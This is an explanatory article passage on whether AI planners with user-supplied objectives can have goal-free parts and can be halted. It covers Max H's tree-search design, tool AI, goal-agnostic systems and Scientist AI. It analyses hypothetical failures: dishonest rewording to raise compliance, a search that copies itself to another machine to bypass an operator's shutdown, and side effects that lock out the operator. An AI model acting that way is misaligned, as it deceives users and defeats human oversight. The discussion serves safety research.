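# Planning systems with user-supplied objectives: whether their parts can be free of goals, and whether they can be halted

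## Planners, objectives and agents

A planner is a computer system that takes a situation and an objective and returns a course of action. The route finder in a phone is a small example. The user enters a destination and asks for the fastest way or the way without tolls, and the program returns a list of turns. Nothing in the program favours one destination over another until the user enters one.

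People who work on AI safety are interested in much stronger planners of this kind, which could plan a vaccination campaign or the construction of a factory. They are interested partly because a system with no objective of its own would seem to have no reason to resist when its operators stop it. Researchers dispute whether that follows. They also dispute the premise, because it is unclear whether a system can plan that well while all of its parts stay free of goals.

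### The five steps of an agent

Most arguments about dangerous AI concern agents, systems that act on the world to bring about outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Advanced nonagent*, a 2016 entry on the reference site Arbital, divides what a standard agent does into five steps:

1. It observes the world.
2. It builds a model of the world from what it has observed.
3. It forecasts, with the model, what various possible actions would lead to.
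4. It chooses among those actions by its utility function, a rule that gives each set of consequences a number.
5. It carries out the choice.

The agent then observes what happened and repeats the process. Yudkowsky's "advanced nonagent" is a powerful program that performs only some of these steps.

The route finder is a weak program of that sort. In the first three steps, it takes in traffic reports and the phone's position, keeps a map with travel times, and forecasts how long each route would take. In the fourth step, it ranks the routes by a rule that came from the user. The driver carries out the fifth step. In general, a planner models and forecasts, ranks options by a rule that someone else supplies, and may or may not help carry out the chosen plan.

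It is tempting to think that the fifth step is the one that matters, and that an agent becomes harmless once people confine it to printing text. Yudkowsky argues that this changes very little. If the system still picks whichever output it expects to have the best consequences, then printing text is simply how it acts, and the people who read the text are one more part of the environment that it can influence. He puts the real difference in step four, and his example is a planning oracle, a system that prints plans for people to follow. An ordinary agent prints the plan π₀ that maximises

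E[U | do(π₀)],

the expected utility of printing it. The oracle maximises

E[U | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan],

the expected utility of printing it on the assumption that people then carry it out.

Suppose plan A would save 1,000 lives if people followed it, and there is a 10% chance that they will. Plan B would save 600, with a 90% chance. The oracle scores each plan as if people will follow it, so it compares 1,000 with 600 and prints A. The agent multiplies the lives saved by the chance that people comply, so it compares 100 with 540 and prints B. Worse, any rewording that makes people more likely to comply raises the agent's score, even if the new wording is dishonest. Such rewording doesn't change the oracle's score.

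### Searching a tree

A planner often uses tree search to get from forecasts to a plan. It examines branching sequences of actions and keeps those that lead to high-scoring states. A state is a description of the world complete enough to predict what an action would do next. *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that this kind of search is computation inside the system, finished before the system acts. A robot that lifts cushions to find a set of keys is searching in a different sense.

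Take a traveller who has to get from a village to a city. The first action is a taxi or a bus to the station, and the second is an express or a slow train. Two choices at each of two steps make four sequences, and each ends in a state with its own time and cost. (The bus reaches the station just after an express has left, so whoever takes it waits for the next.)

| First action | Second action | Total time | Total cost |
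|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Express | 90 minutes | £80 |
| Taxi | Slow train | 140 minutes | £45 |
| Bus | Express | 150 minutes | £53 |
| Bus | Slow train | 170 minutes | £18 |

The search uses two components, a world model and an evaluation function. The world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Given "at home, nothing spent" and "taxi", it returns "at the station after 20 minutes, £30 spent". Given that state and "express", it returns the first row of the table. The evaluation function takes a predicted state and returns a score. If the score is minus the number of minutes, the highest of the four scores is −90, and the search returns taxi and express. If the score is minus the number of pounds, the highest is −18, and the same search returns bus and slow train. Both runs use the same tree and predictions.

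A third evaluation function shows why the search evaluates whole sequences. Suppose the traveller wants the cheapest journey that takes no more than 150 minutes. The bus is £27 cheaper than the taxi, so a program that chose the first step on price alone would choose the bus. But after the bus, only the express arrives in time, which brings the total to £53. The taxi and slow train would have met the time limit for £45.

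The user supplies the objective as an evaluation function, which may not capture what the user meant. A traveller who asks for the cheapest journey may not have meant one that ends at a deserted station after midnight. *Searching for Solutions* notes that, in real route finders, the "best" route can mean the shortest, the quickest, or some mixture of time, money and scenery, and that people may be unable to state the trade-offs they would accept. Once somebody has written the preferences down, the remaining problem is a search with a complicated cost function.

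### Why a search needs pruning

A computer can easily check four sequences. But ten possible actions at each of six steps give 10⁶, or a million, sequences, and a real problem may offer thousands of actions over hundreds of steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) lists this exponential growth among the reasons current robot planners fail on long tasks. A pruning heuristic is a component that selects the few actions the search will examine at each step. If it selects three of the ten, 3⁶ = 729 sequences remain, fewer than one in a thousand.

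A search that uses a heuristic to discard actions can never find a plan that begins with a discarded one. A good heuristic therefore has to identify, at least roughly, which actions are promising for the particular objective. One that discards taxis because they are expensive would serve a traveller who wants to save money but fail one who is in a hurry. For this reason, in the design that Max H, a writer on the forum LessWrong, sketches in *steering systems*, the heuristic receives the evaluation function as an input.

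Game-playing programs have shown how much a search can gain by being selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs, and lost none of their 100 games. A neural network guided its search by giving a probability for each move in a position and an estimate of how the game would end. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the move probabilities limit the breadth of the search tree, and the estimate limits its depth, since the search can stop at a position and use the estimate instead of playing on to the end.

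### Objectives from training and objectives from the user

AlphaZero plans by searching a tree, but its user does not choose the objective. In training, each practice game ended with a result under the rules of chess, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network so that its estimates of the result became more accurate and its move probabilities came closer to the moves that the search ranked highest. The aim of winning therefore shaped both outputs. AlphaZero has no setting for keeping a game level in order to teach a beginner. Reversing the sign of its estimates would not make it good at losing either, because the move probabilities would still direct the search towards strong moves.

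In a planner of the kind at issue here, the objective is a parameter, something that the user can change while the rest of the system stays as it is. Working examples exist in robotics. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a world model for a robot arm on less than 62 hours of video, with no labels for what the robot was trying to do or whether it had succeeded. To set a task, the user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system turns the photograph into an array of numbers, z_g, predicts the corresponding array for each candidate sequence of movements, and looks for the sequence a₁, …, a_T that minimises

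‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

Here s is the position of the robot's hand and gripper, z encodes the current camera image, P is the world model, and the bars denote the distance between the prediction and the photograph. Changing the photograph changes z_g but does not require retraining P.

It is hard to get a photograph of a goal that has not happened yet, so *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the user describe the goal in a sentence. The system scores each predicted future by how well the sentence describes it. In simulation, it completed 87% of 288 tasks whose wording and pictures were new to it. The researchers also fine-tuned ten models on the same demonstrations to turn instructions directly into movements, and these completed 22% on average. The tasks reused twelve motions from the training data, so the planner only had to pick the right one. This limits the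 result, but it also means the test comes close to measuring whether a new objective supplied by the user affects which action the planner chooses.

In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) separate target and prediction more sharply. They kept the same world models and search procedure, but scored the planner's predictions against a nearby waypoint on a route to the final goal instead of against the goal itself. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. They also prove that a planner which scores short searches by distance to the final goal can get stuck even when every prediction is exact. In their example, a point has to travel along the curve y = x² to the goal at (2, 4). The squared distance to the goal is 18 at x = −1 and about 20.3 at x = −0.5, which is further along the route. Every move within the planner's horizon makes the score worse,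 so the point never moves.

Under this remedy, the user supplies the final goal, but the software picks the waypoints from recorded data, so an intermediate target that no user chose determines the robot's next movement. This is harmless when a robot arm is pushing blocks, but it means that a user can supply a system's overall objective without choosing the target it is working towards at a given moment.

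### Finding a plan and carrying it out

A search changes nothing outside the computer. If the traveller closes the program halfway through, nobody has ordered a taxi. Carrying out the plan is a separate step, and who does it doesn't depend on where the objective came from. The driver gives the route finder its objective and also does the driving. A chess player who follows AlphaZero's advice makes the moves by hand, for an objective set in training. The robot arm gets its objective from the user's photograph and does the moving itself.

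That last arrangement makes planning harder to distinguish from acting. As Assran and colleagues describe it, the robot plans several movements ahead, makes only the first, looks at the result and plans again. This keeps small prediction errors from accumulating. It also puts all five of Yudkowsky's steps inside one machine, with only the ranking rule coming from outside. An operator who stops such a system mid-task ends the search but does not put back anything the robot has already moved.

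### Goal-directed, convergent, corrigible

Three more terms carry much of the argument.

A system is *goal-directed*, or *agentic*, if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it tends to bring about certain outcomes. The usual sign is that when something blocks one way to the outcome, the system finds another. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, but they do not all agree on what counts as goal-directed.

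*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, serve most objectives. Money helps both a traveller who wants speed and one who wants comfort, even if neither cares about money for its own sake. The claim is about which steps are useful for reaching objectives, so it does not depend on a machine having anything like an instinct for survival.

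A system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown by its operators without working against them. The word is of little use for a system too weak to work against anyone, such as a pocket calculator.

A goal-directed system that is switched off usually stops bringing about its outcome. If it is capable enough to foresee this, avoiding shutdown is one of the intermediate steps that serve its objective, and its builders will have to work hard to make it corrigible. A planner appears to avoid this problem, because its objective arrives with the request, its search ends when it has returned a plan, and it has no outcome of its own that a shutdown would prevent. Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", a system that works out options and leaves the acting to people, relies on a similar separation between planning and pursuing an outcome.

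The parts of a strong planner are complex. Its world model has to predict people and institutions, and its pruning heuristic has to identify good first actions for new objectives. If both are large trained networks, nobody wrote their inner workings by hand. Labelling them "predicts states" or "selects actions" on a diagram does not establish what happens inside them, or what kind of system they form when they run together to choose actions that lead towards a high score. This raises the question of whether anything inside the planner has goals of its own when the objective comes from outside.

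## A tree-search planner whose evaluation function the user supplies

In April 2023, Max H published a design that connects a tree search to a web browser so that the search can act on the world. The post, *steering systems*, uses that name for any system that, given a set of actions and a specification of outcomes, chooses actions that bring about those outcomes better than a smart human could with the same actions. It argues that harmless parts can make up a dangerous whole. Max H's follow-up later that month, *Paying the corrigibility tax*, adds that the design is not meant to be practical. Later in 2023, Max H used the same design to argue that a programmer could halt such a system without any part of it resisting.

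### The four parts

The design has an initial action set A, a world model W, an evaluation function E and a pruning heuristic P. A is a list. The other three are functions:

- W: (state, action, observation if there is one) → (next state, next actions)
- E: state → score
- P: (state, E, actions) → some of those actions

A contains all the actions available to the program at the start. In Max H's example, these are the commands in Playwright, a software library that lets a program open web pages, click and type. The list can grow, which is why W returns a new set of actions along with the next state. For instance, opening a supermarket's website makes its buttons available. *Paying the corrigibility tax* describes how the system can use the browser alone to write a second program on a website that hosts and runs code. This changes a few kilobytes on somebody else's disk, but it also gives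 the system a new action, running that program.

W can also take an observation as input, which it uses to correct its prediction after the system has actually carried out an action. W is modeled on Dreamer, a system that uses a learned world model to play Atari games and Minecraft, although W would have to cover the real world.

E can be a formula, a neural network trained on states that people have scored, or a person who reads a description of a state and rates it. E only has to return a score, and its scores need not reflect coherent preferences. Because E receives only a state, the steps that led to that state affect the score only if they leave a trace in it. An E that checks for groceries on the doorstep gives the same score regardless of whose card paid for them.

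P receives E as an input because the promising actions depend on the objective. The system can therefore take on a new objective only if P can handle it. P also marks each action it selects, either for execution in the real world or for prediction by W alone.

A neural network, a conventional program or a human can fill any of these roles, as long as it does the job at least as well and as fast as a person could. Max H mostly imagines W and P as large trained models.

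### One pass through the search

About twenty lines of pseudocode join the parts. The opening lines obtain W and P ready-made from an imaginary AI company and build E from example states that people have scored. The rest is mainly one function, which takes a state and the actions available in it and works as follows:

1. Score the state with E. If the score is above a target, print the chain of steps that led to this state and stop the whole search.
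2. Otherwise, give P the state, E and the available actions, and get back a short list of actions.
3. For every action on the list, in parallel, carry it out, record what happened, and use W to produce the new state and the new actions.
4. Go back to step 1 with each new state.

Suppose a user wants milk, bread and eggs delivered by six o'clock for no more than £20. The user's E gives 100 to a state that meets these conditions and 0 to every other state, and the target is 99. The search begins with a blank browser window, which scores 0. The browser could open any page on the internet, but P returns just two actions, opening supermarket X's site and opening supermarket Y's site.

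The code carries out both. X's site shows no deliveries until tomorrow, and W includes this in the new state, which also scores 0. P finds nothing worth trying from there and returns an empty list, which ends the branch. Y has a delivery slot at five. There, P returns a single action at each step, starting with typing "milk" into the search box, until the basket contains all three items for £17. Every state along the way scores 0, so E gives the search no guidance. P chooses each step by working out what would eventually lead to a high score.

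The next action is to click the payment button. If P marks it for execution, the program clicks, the shop confirms the order, and W predicts a state in which the groceries arrive at five. E gives this predicted state 100, so the search stops while the groceries are still in the shop. If the van breaks down, no program is running that could order from somewhere else.

P could also mark the payment for prediction only. W then predicts the same delivery, E gives the same score, and the search stops without placing an order. The user gets the printed chain of steps and has to click the button. So the same few lines can produce either advice or a purchase. The pseudocode as written carries out every action that P selects, although a comment calls this step optional.

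Max H has the search execute actions to keep prediction errors from building up, which is also why the robot arm of Assran and colleagues observes the result of each movement. Max H could probably write a script that orders something from Amazon and works the first time, but doesn't expect to manage much more than that without seeing the results. With a perfect world model, the search would not need to execute any actions.

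*Paying the corrigibility tax* lists the drawbacks: an action may be irreversible, expensive or slow, or it may interfere with other branches of the search. If X had also had a delivery slot, both branches might have paid, and the household would have received two deliveries. Predicted branches can all start from the same state, but a branch that the program executes starts from a world that other branches may already have changed. The robot arm avoids this by choosing one movement before it acts, whereas Max H's code can try several alternatives at once in the real world.

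### Which part does the steering

Max H writes that P does most of the planning, because its task amounts to finding a route to a high-scoring world. A person playing the role of P might write down ten broad plans and return the first action of each. At each later point, they would return the next action in the plan, several actions if the plan looked promising enough to try in different versions, or none if it looked hopeless. To do this, P needs a rough world model of its own. With unlimited time and a perfect W, P could be very crude, since the search could examine every possible sequence of actions. P has to resemble a strategic planner more closely as the available time shrinks.

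Yet Max H also claims in the same post that most of the steering comes from the joining code, citing the way people were building agents from language models in 2023. Training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but a single developer could then write a short script that chained calls to the model and connected it to outside services. The script let the model pursue a task, whereas on its own it only completed text, which Max H does not count as steering anything in the real world.

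The system needs both the joining code and a P that selects actions better than chance. Without the joining code, W, E and P are three functions that return an answer when called, but nothing feeds the output of one into another, so no groceries get ordered. If the code stays but P selects actions at random, the system will rarely succeed, because hardly any sequences of clicks end with the right basket and a paid order. It therefore makes little sense to credit either one with "most" of the steering. The GPT-4 example does support the view that adding the joining code takes little work and turns a set of functions into something that brings about outcomes.

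An inspector who examined the parts separately might therefore find that W only predicts, E only scores and P only makes lists, and still know little about how the three behave in a loop.

The code may also matter less as P improves. If P can already write ten excellent plans, a much simpler loop would be enough, one that repeatedly gets the next action from P and carries it out. The loop would still be necessary, but P would contain almost everything that determined the system's behaviour, apart from the user's objective.

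A related proposal on LessWrong builds the whole search around one language model trained only to predict text. The system holds a conversation with a person, who gives it a score at the end. It chooses its messages by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations and spends more effort on those that have scored well. The language model predicts the person's replies, as W would, and estimates the final score, as E would. It also performs much of P's function, because the search chooses symbols in a compressed version of each message, and the compression uses the language model's probabilities so that even randomly chosen symbols tend to decode into sensible text.

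In that design, the candidate conversations stay inside the computer until the system sends a message, whereas Max H's program may click real buttons while it is still searching. The proposal also describes its result quite differently, since its stated aim is to turn a language model into an agent that people can analyse as an approximate utility maximiser. The language model only predicts text, and the designer calls the combination of the model and a search procedure an agent.

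### The halting argument

Max H's argument about halting appears in a comment on *FAQ* (2023), a set of questions and answers by another LessWrong writer, porby, about "goal-agnostic" systems, roughly those with no built-in preferences about the outside world. Max H suggested the tree-search design as an example, with the evaluation function "left as a free variable" for the user to fill in. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

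- None of the parts is goal-directed.
- The parts do not cohere into something that is goal-directed.
- Therefore the programmer can always halt the system "without any part of the system having any preference for or against that".

The evaluation function E is a free variable, a symbol with no assigned value, like x in x + 2. Until the user supplies E, the program can't complete its first step because it can't score the starting state. At that stage the system has no objective, but there is also no search to halt. The premise about coherence therefore has to be true of the system with E filled in, such as the one searching for a way to get milk, bread and eggs delivered by six.

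Leaving the objective as a free variable helps the argument somewhat, because the objective need not be stored in W, P or the joining code. If the parts have no goals, nothing carries over from one user's objective to the next.

### What the parts have to be like

A and the joining code are easy to check, since anyone can read them. W, E and P are harder.

The world model W has to predict what would happen and do nothing else. It never selects an action, but its predictions determine which branches score well. If W had an aim of its own, it could therefore influence the outcome through biased predictions, for example by forecasting that only one supermarket delivers on time. A W that is merely inaccurate will also mislead the search, but without favouring any particular result.

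E has to score states by the user's criteria. This is easy to accept if E is a formula, but Max H's design also allows a person to do the scoring, and people have goals. A rater paid by the hour, for example, might well prefer the search to continue. The halting argument's premise is false for that version, so the argument applies to fewer systems than the design permits.

P has the most demanding job, because it has to be good at finding ways to achieve almost any objective without favouring one of its own. Max H argues that P need not be goal-directed, just as nothing goal-directed is involved in asking a person or a language model for ten plans and the first step of each. The comparison shows that one can plan for an objective without sharing it. A travel agent who hates skiing can still plan an excellent skiing holiday. But the travel agent may also want a commission, which can affect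 which hotels appear on the list. The halting argument needs a P that has the travel agent's skill but no similar incentive that influences its plans.

The post allows P to be an agent built from a language model, prompted to plan tasks and choose actions. Such a P would seem to be goal-directed, at least while planning. A defender of the argument would have to exclude this version or explain why a goal that lasts only for one call to P can't produce a preference about being halted.

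*Paying the corrigibility tax* states the underlying assumption that the parts either cannot "break out" of the system and act as agents in their own right, or do not desire to. *Steering systems* conceded this to the other side because it was arguing that the whole could be dangerous even if the assumption held for every part. But the halting argument depends on the assumption, and apart from the comparison with asking a person for plans, Max H gives little reason to think that a very capable P would satisfy it.

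### What the whole has to be like

If "goal-directed" has its usual behavioural meaning, the premise about coherence is doubtful, because the grocery search found another way to reach its outcome when X had no deliveries. Any system that meets Max H's definition of a steering system will also find another way when one is blocked, because otherwise it would steer poorly.

So the argument needs a narrower sense, in which a system can work towards getting groceries without working to keep itself running. That seems possible. A route finder gives a new route when a road is closed, and nobody worries that it will prevent the driver from turning off the phone. For Max H's system to be like this, the code, W, P and E have to meet some further conditions.

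The joining code must contain no step that detects or resists an attempt to stop it, and the pseudocode meets this condition. It passes the state and the available actions from one step to the next and has no variable for whether it is still running. But it has no time limit, so if no state reaches the target, the search continues for as long as P keeps returning actions.

The conditions on W and P are harder to meet, because a good world model may include the computer running the search. Suppose W predicts that the operator will stop the program before it reaches the checkout, and that no groceries will arrive. P then suggests starting a copy of the program on another machine. W predicts that the copy will place the order, and E gives the resulting state 100. W's prediction is accurate, P's suggestion would work, and E has correctly scored a successful delivery. None of them has a preference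 about staying in operation, yet the search has found a way to bypass the operator by the same procedure that took it from X to Y.

To prevent this, W could leave the program out of its predictions, P could be unable to propose such actions, or E could give a low score to states in which an extra copy is running. Each is a separate design decision, and none follows from the parts having no goals. A user thinking only about groceries would probably not have written such an E. The coherence premise has to be established for each combination of W, P and E, and the user can change E with every request.

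### What the conclusion covers

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about preferences inside the system. The system's past actions can still have effects after it stops, even if no part of it wanted anything. If the programmer stops the grocery search after the payment, the groceries still arrive. If the search has written and started a second program on another website, that program may keep running after the search ends.

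The word "always" also goes beyond the premises. A system that has no preference against being halted may still be hard to halt, for instance because it runs on many machines or finishes before anyone can react. It also has no preference for remaining easy to halt, so its plan might, as a side effect, change the password that the operator needs to stop the program. The search would count this against the plan only if E gave the plan a lower score for it.

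In the same comment, Max H warned that a very powerful goal-agnostic system might cause vast and irreversible accidents, because it would have no reason of its own to check carefully for unintended effects. porby agreed in reply that a version of the design might count as goal-agnostic, but expected it to need extra constraints on the other parts. Many ways of building those parts, porby argued, could make it harder for a user to choose an evaluation function that isn't harmful.

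## The view that planning can be separated from having goals

The halting argument depends on a component that is very good at finding ways to reach an objective but has no objective of its own. Several writers have argued that people can build such a component, or something close to it. Some would have it make plans, while others would have it only predict what will happen. Part of the idea comes from Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, rather than a single agent with its own aims.

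### Reporting an action instead of taking it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for this view in 2012, as part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example is Google Maps. He sees no reason to expect such a program to trick the user, since it isn't trying to increase anything by getting the user to accept a route.

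He generalises the example by comparing two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. (This P has nothing to do with the pruning heuristic of the same letter.) They differ in what comes next:

- An agent executes A.
- A tool reports A in a form that people can understand, along with the intermediate outcomes A would probably cause and other actions that score highly.

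Neither the tool's calculation nor its report is an instruction to make P large, so Karnofsky calls it "a category error" to describe the tool as wanting anything. Wherever the calculation is a distinct step in the code, programmers can have the software report the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software has such a step. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply have displayed its top answers with their scores.

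Turning a tool into an agent is just as easy. In Max H's program, it only takes a different mark on the payment step. Several commenters on Karnofsky's post expected people to turn tools into agents because agents are faster and more capable. Karnofsky had already answered a version of this objection in which teams race to build agents to gain power. He wrote that such teams would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security against them. He claimed that a powerful tool is possible and much safer than an agent, but not that having tools would keep people from building agents.

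Another objection was that good scoring needs data, and that collecting data means acting on the world. Karnofsky's tool treats its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports what to collect and why, and a person decides whether to collect it. Programmers could later drop human review for particular kinds of request, once reviewers had found those requests sound.

A harder problem, which one commenter pointed out, is that P could measure what follows if people carry out A or what follows if the program outputs A. This is the difference between Yudkowsky's planning oracle and an ordinary agent, so Karnofsky's charge of a category error holds only for a tool that scores each action by assuming people carry it out.

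In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong argued that the difficulty lies in the report. A driver can judge a route because everybody knows what a left turn is. For a more ambitious objective, the best action might be a long series of typed commands, which nobody could judge without a summary. The program then needs a criterion for good summaries. If the criterion is that people will later agree that the summary was good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree will score very well. Users can't fix this by picking the summaries they like best, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. Armstrong's argument implies that programmers have to specify the report with about as much care as they would an agent's objective, though it doesn't show that calculating A involves a goal.

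One of Karnofsky's premises was that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. He presented this as an intuition in which he was not highly confident. Some systems don't work this way. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to turn instructions directly into movements, and these models have no separate scoring step whose results a programmer could print.

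### Planning for an aim that one does not hold

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author, who name Drexler's work as a major inspiration, divided an agent into four features:

- *Goals* are the things the agent acts to achieve.
- *Implementation capacity* is its means of getting things done, such as tools, money or staff.
- *Situational awareness* is its knowledge of its circumstances, including which facts matter.
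- *Planning capacity* is a function that takes a choice situation and a goal and returns an action that serves the goal reasonably well.

One person usually has all four in a tangle. But people often spread them over two parties, and the authors expect AI to make finer divisions possible:

| Arrangement | Supplied by one party | Supplied by the other |
|---|---|---|
| A client and a coach | Goals, awareness, implementation | Planning |
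| A company and its board of directors | Goals, implementation | Awareness, planning |
| An employer and a hired web developer | Goals, broad awareness, the overall plan | Implementation, with some local awareness and planning |
| A patient in a coma and the doctor | Goals | Awareness, planning, implementation |

The company is an especially clear case. It has no mind, but it has the goal of maximising shareholder value, and its directors have a legal duty to plan for that goal whatever they care about privately. A planner with a user-supplied evaluation function divides the work the same way. The user supplies the goal and may carry out the plan, the world model provides the awareness, and the search and its pruning heuristic do the planning.

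Cotton-Barratt and his co-author argue that a system can in principle plan without any goals of its own, because people already plan for aims they reject. A householder can work out how to break into her own house. People preparing for an opponent have to work out what the opponent would do, and their own values only get in the way.

But like the travel agent who hates skiing, the householder still has her own aims, since she does the exercise to choose better locks. Professional standards, pay and the threat of a lawsuit help keep the private aims of coaches, directors and doctors out of their advice. The builders of a planner would have to get the same result by training a network or by checking its plans afterwards.

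The paper itself warns about *ulterior motives*, other goals of the planner that distort its plans. Developers might find it hard to build strong general-purpose planning without accidentally including something goal-directed, or they might insert a motive on purpose. Some distortions are not ulterior motives. A friend who never suggests anything illegal gives biased advice, but this bias is a limit on the plans and is unlikely to grow into a search for power.

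In practice, a planning component with a goal of its own could be hard to tell apart from one without. Suppose a pruning heuristic never proposes supermarket X. It may have learned from old data that X delivers late, or it may favour plans that bring users back to supermarket Y. Either way, it would produce the same lists of actions until somebody tested it on a case in which X was clearly better and the loyalty of Y's customers was not at stake. Cotton-Barratt and his co-author make no strong claim about how easy it would be to build planning capacity without ulterior motives. They argue that the design is coherent and deserves exploration.

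### Preferences that depend on the input

porby's proposal allows a system to have preferences, as long as they are of a harmless kind. In the *FAQ*, porby calls a system goal-agnostic if it meets two conditions:

1. A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the outside world that it won't let people correct.
2. Nobody can describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The best description is a coherent agent, one that acts as if it maximised expected utility, whose utility depends only on giving the right output for each input.

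porby uses "negligible" to mean a probability much smaller than 0.1%, more like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text.

An imaginary machine with a switch shows why the definition needs the condition about random samples. The machine does nothing when the switch is to the left, but tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can when the switch is to the right. It has no unconditional preference for bad outcomes, because its behavior depends on the switch, but a careless user still has an even chance of disaster. porby compares a large language model to a machine whose switch has 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of them disastrous, and is set by the text the user types.

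A conditional preference applies only given a certain input. An example is a preference for strong moves when the text so far records a game of chess. In the discussion below the *FAQ*, porby says that a thermostat people can set to any temperature is goal-agnostic, though not in a very interesting way, and that it stops being goal-agnostic once somebody sets it to 72 degrees. Likewise, a planner may meet the definition while its evaluation function is blank and fail it as soon as the user asks for groceries.

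porby expects training on prediction to produce conditional preferences, for a reason that a small case makes clear. Suppose a network learns to predict the moves of two players, one of ordinary chess and one of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces leaks into its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse, and training reduces the leak. The preference survives only where the game is antichess. As the training data come to include thousands of other agents, along with computer programs and logs of physical experiments, fewer and fewer preferences are useful everywhere. porby puts the chance that an unconditional one develops gradually under such training at effectively zero.

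The network might still come to *want* to predict well, and distort some predictions to make later ones easier. porby argues that the usual training of language models penalises this directly. For each word xₜ in a text, the network pays a loss of

−log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability it gave to that word. The earlier words come from the text and not from the network's own output, so distorting one prediction can't make the next word easier. Suppose that the next word is "river" 60% of the time and "road" 40% of the time. A network that gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.673 (using natural logarithms). If it shifts to 50% each for some ulterior purpose, the average rises to 0.693, and training pushes it back. Had the network earned points for the total number of correct predictions in a text that it was writing itself, steering the text towards easy words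 would have paid.

porby limits this argument to models trained in a certain way. A network trained to predict one particular human would not be goal-agnostic, because that human has preferences about the world. Fine-tuning a model into a helpful assistant may make some of the assistant's values unconditional. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards the model only for a distant result could teach it goals that nobody can foresee. porby does not prove that current or future models are goal-agnostic, and suggests looking for evidence that they are not.

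The *FAQ* also says that goal-agnostic systems are not optimisers with a goal that users can swap at will. Max H's tree search is close to being such an optimiser, but porby thought it might still qualify as goal-agnostic with extra constraints on its modules, which it would need to meet the first condition. porby added that, unlike a plain language model, the search operates on states of the world by default. The difference matters when a request leaves something out. A good predictor of human text can infer that someone who asks for cheap groceries doesn't want them paid for with a stolen card. The search will avoid using a stolen card only if the evaluation function penalises doing so or the pruning heuristic excludes it.

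In the same discussion, porby wrote that a combination of goal-agnostic systems is not necessarily goal-agnostic. So even if the world model and the heuristic were both goal-agnostic, that would not prove the halting argument's premise about the whole system.

### Predicting without a stake in the answer

Steven Byrnes has suggested a system that does less than any of these. His non-consequentialist oracle receives a question, searches its world model for a fixed number of steps, and returns its best guess. It never models the effects of its own answer. Byrnes argues that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require predicting how the listener will react. It might still mislead people with a wrong answer, but it would not have chosen the answer for that effect. How to build such an oracle is, in his view, an open question. Part of the difficulty is that a good world model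 includes people who ask oracles questions and act on the replies, so the builders would have to stop the oracle from using that model to predict the effects of its own answers.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors take a different approach to the same danger. They introduce "Scientist AI", which consists of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference component that uses those theories to answer questions. It can predict the effects of its own answers, but its training never rewards it for those effects. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one".

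The builders have to avoid two sources of unwanted goals. One is the training text, which people wrote to persuade, please or deceive. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the text so that each claim carries its source. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." This record is true, and the system separately assigns a probability to the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth. A thousand more pages by people who believe in a flat Earth would teach the system about those people without raising the probability it assigns to the Earth being flat.

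The other source is reward for results. LawZero requires training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must not favour one version of the system over another because of what its predictions bring about. A developer may keep the version that best explains a fixed set of data, but not the version whose forecasts led to the happiest customers. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast can help to make itself true when people act on it. To address this, they propose asking during training only for the probability of an event *if* the system were to output a given number, and asking this for many numbers. They describe accurate evaluation of these hypothetical cases as an open problem.

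The same paper uses a narrower test of goal-directedness than the behavioural one: a system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. By this test, a classifier trained on the plain likelihood of its data is free of goals, but one whose training counts errors on one category double is goal-directed. A chess engine is also goal-directed, because it favours winning over losing.

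### A bound on dangerous predictors

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed claim of safety so far. Its Predictor, Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability. Training pushes Q(y | x) towards Pr(y | x, D), the probability that an ideal reasoner with a broad, neutral prior would give after learning the data D. The Predictor does not choose actions. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, controls which queries it receives and how its outputs are used.

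The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. People first specify a harmful event H. For each answer, the guardrail calculates

logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it),

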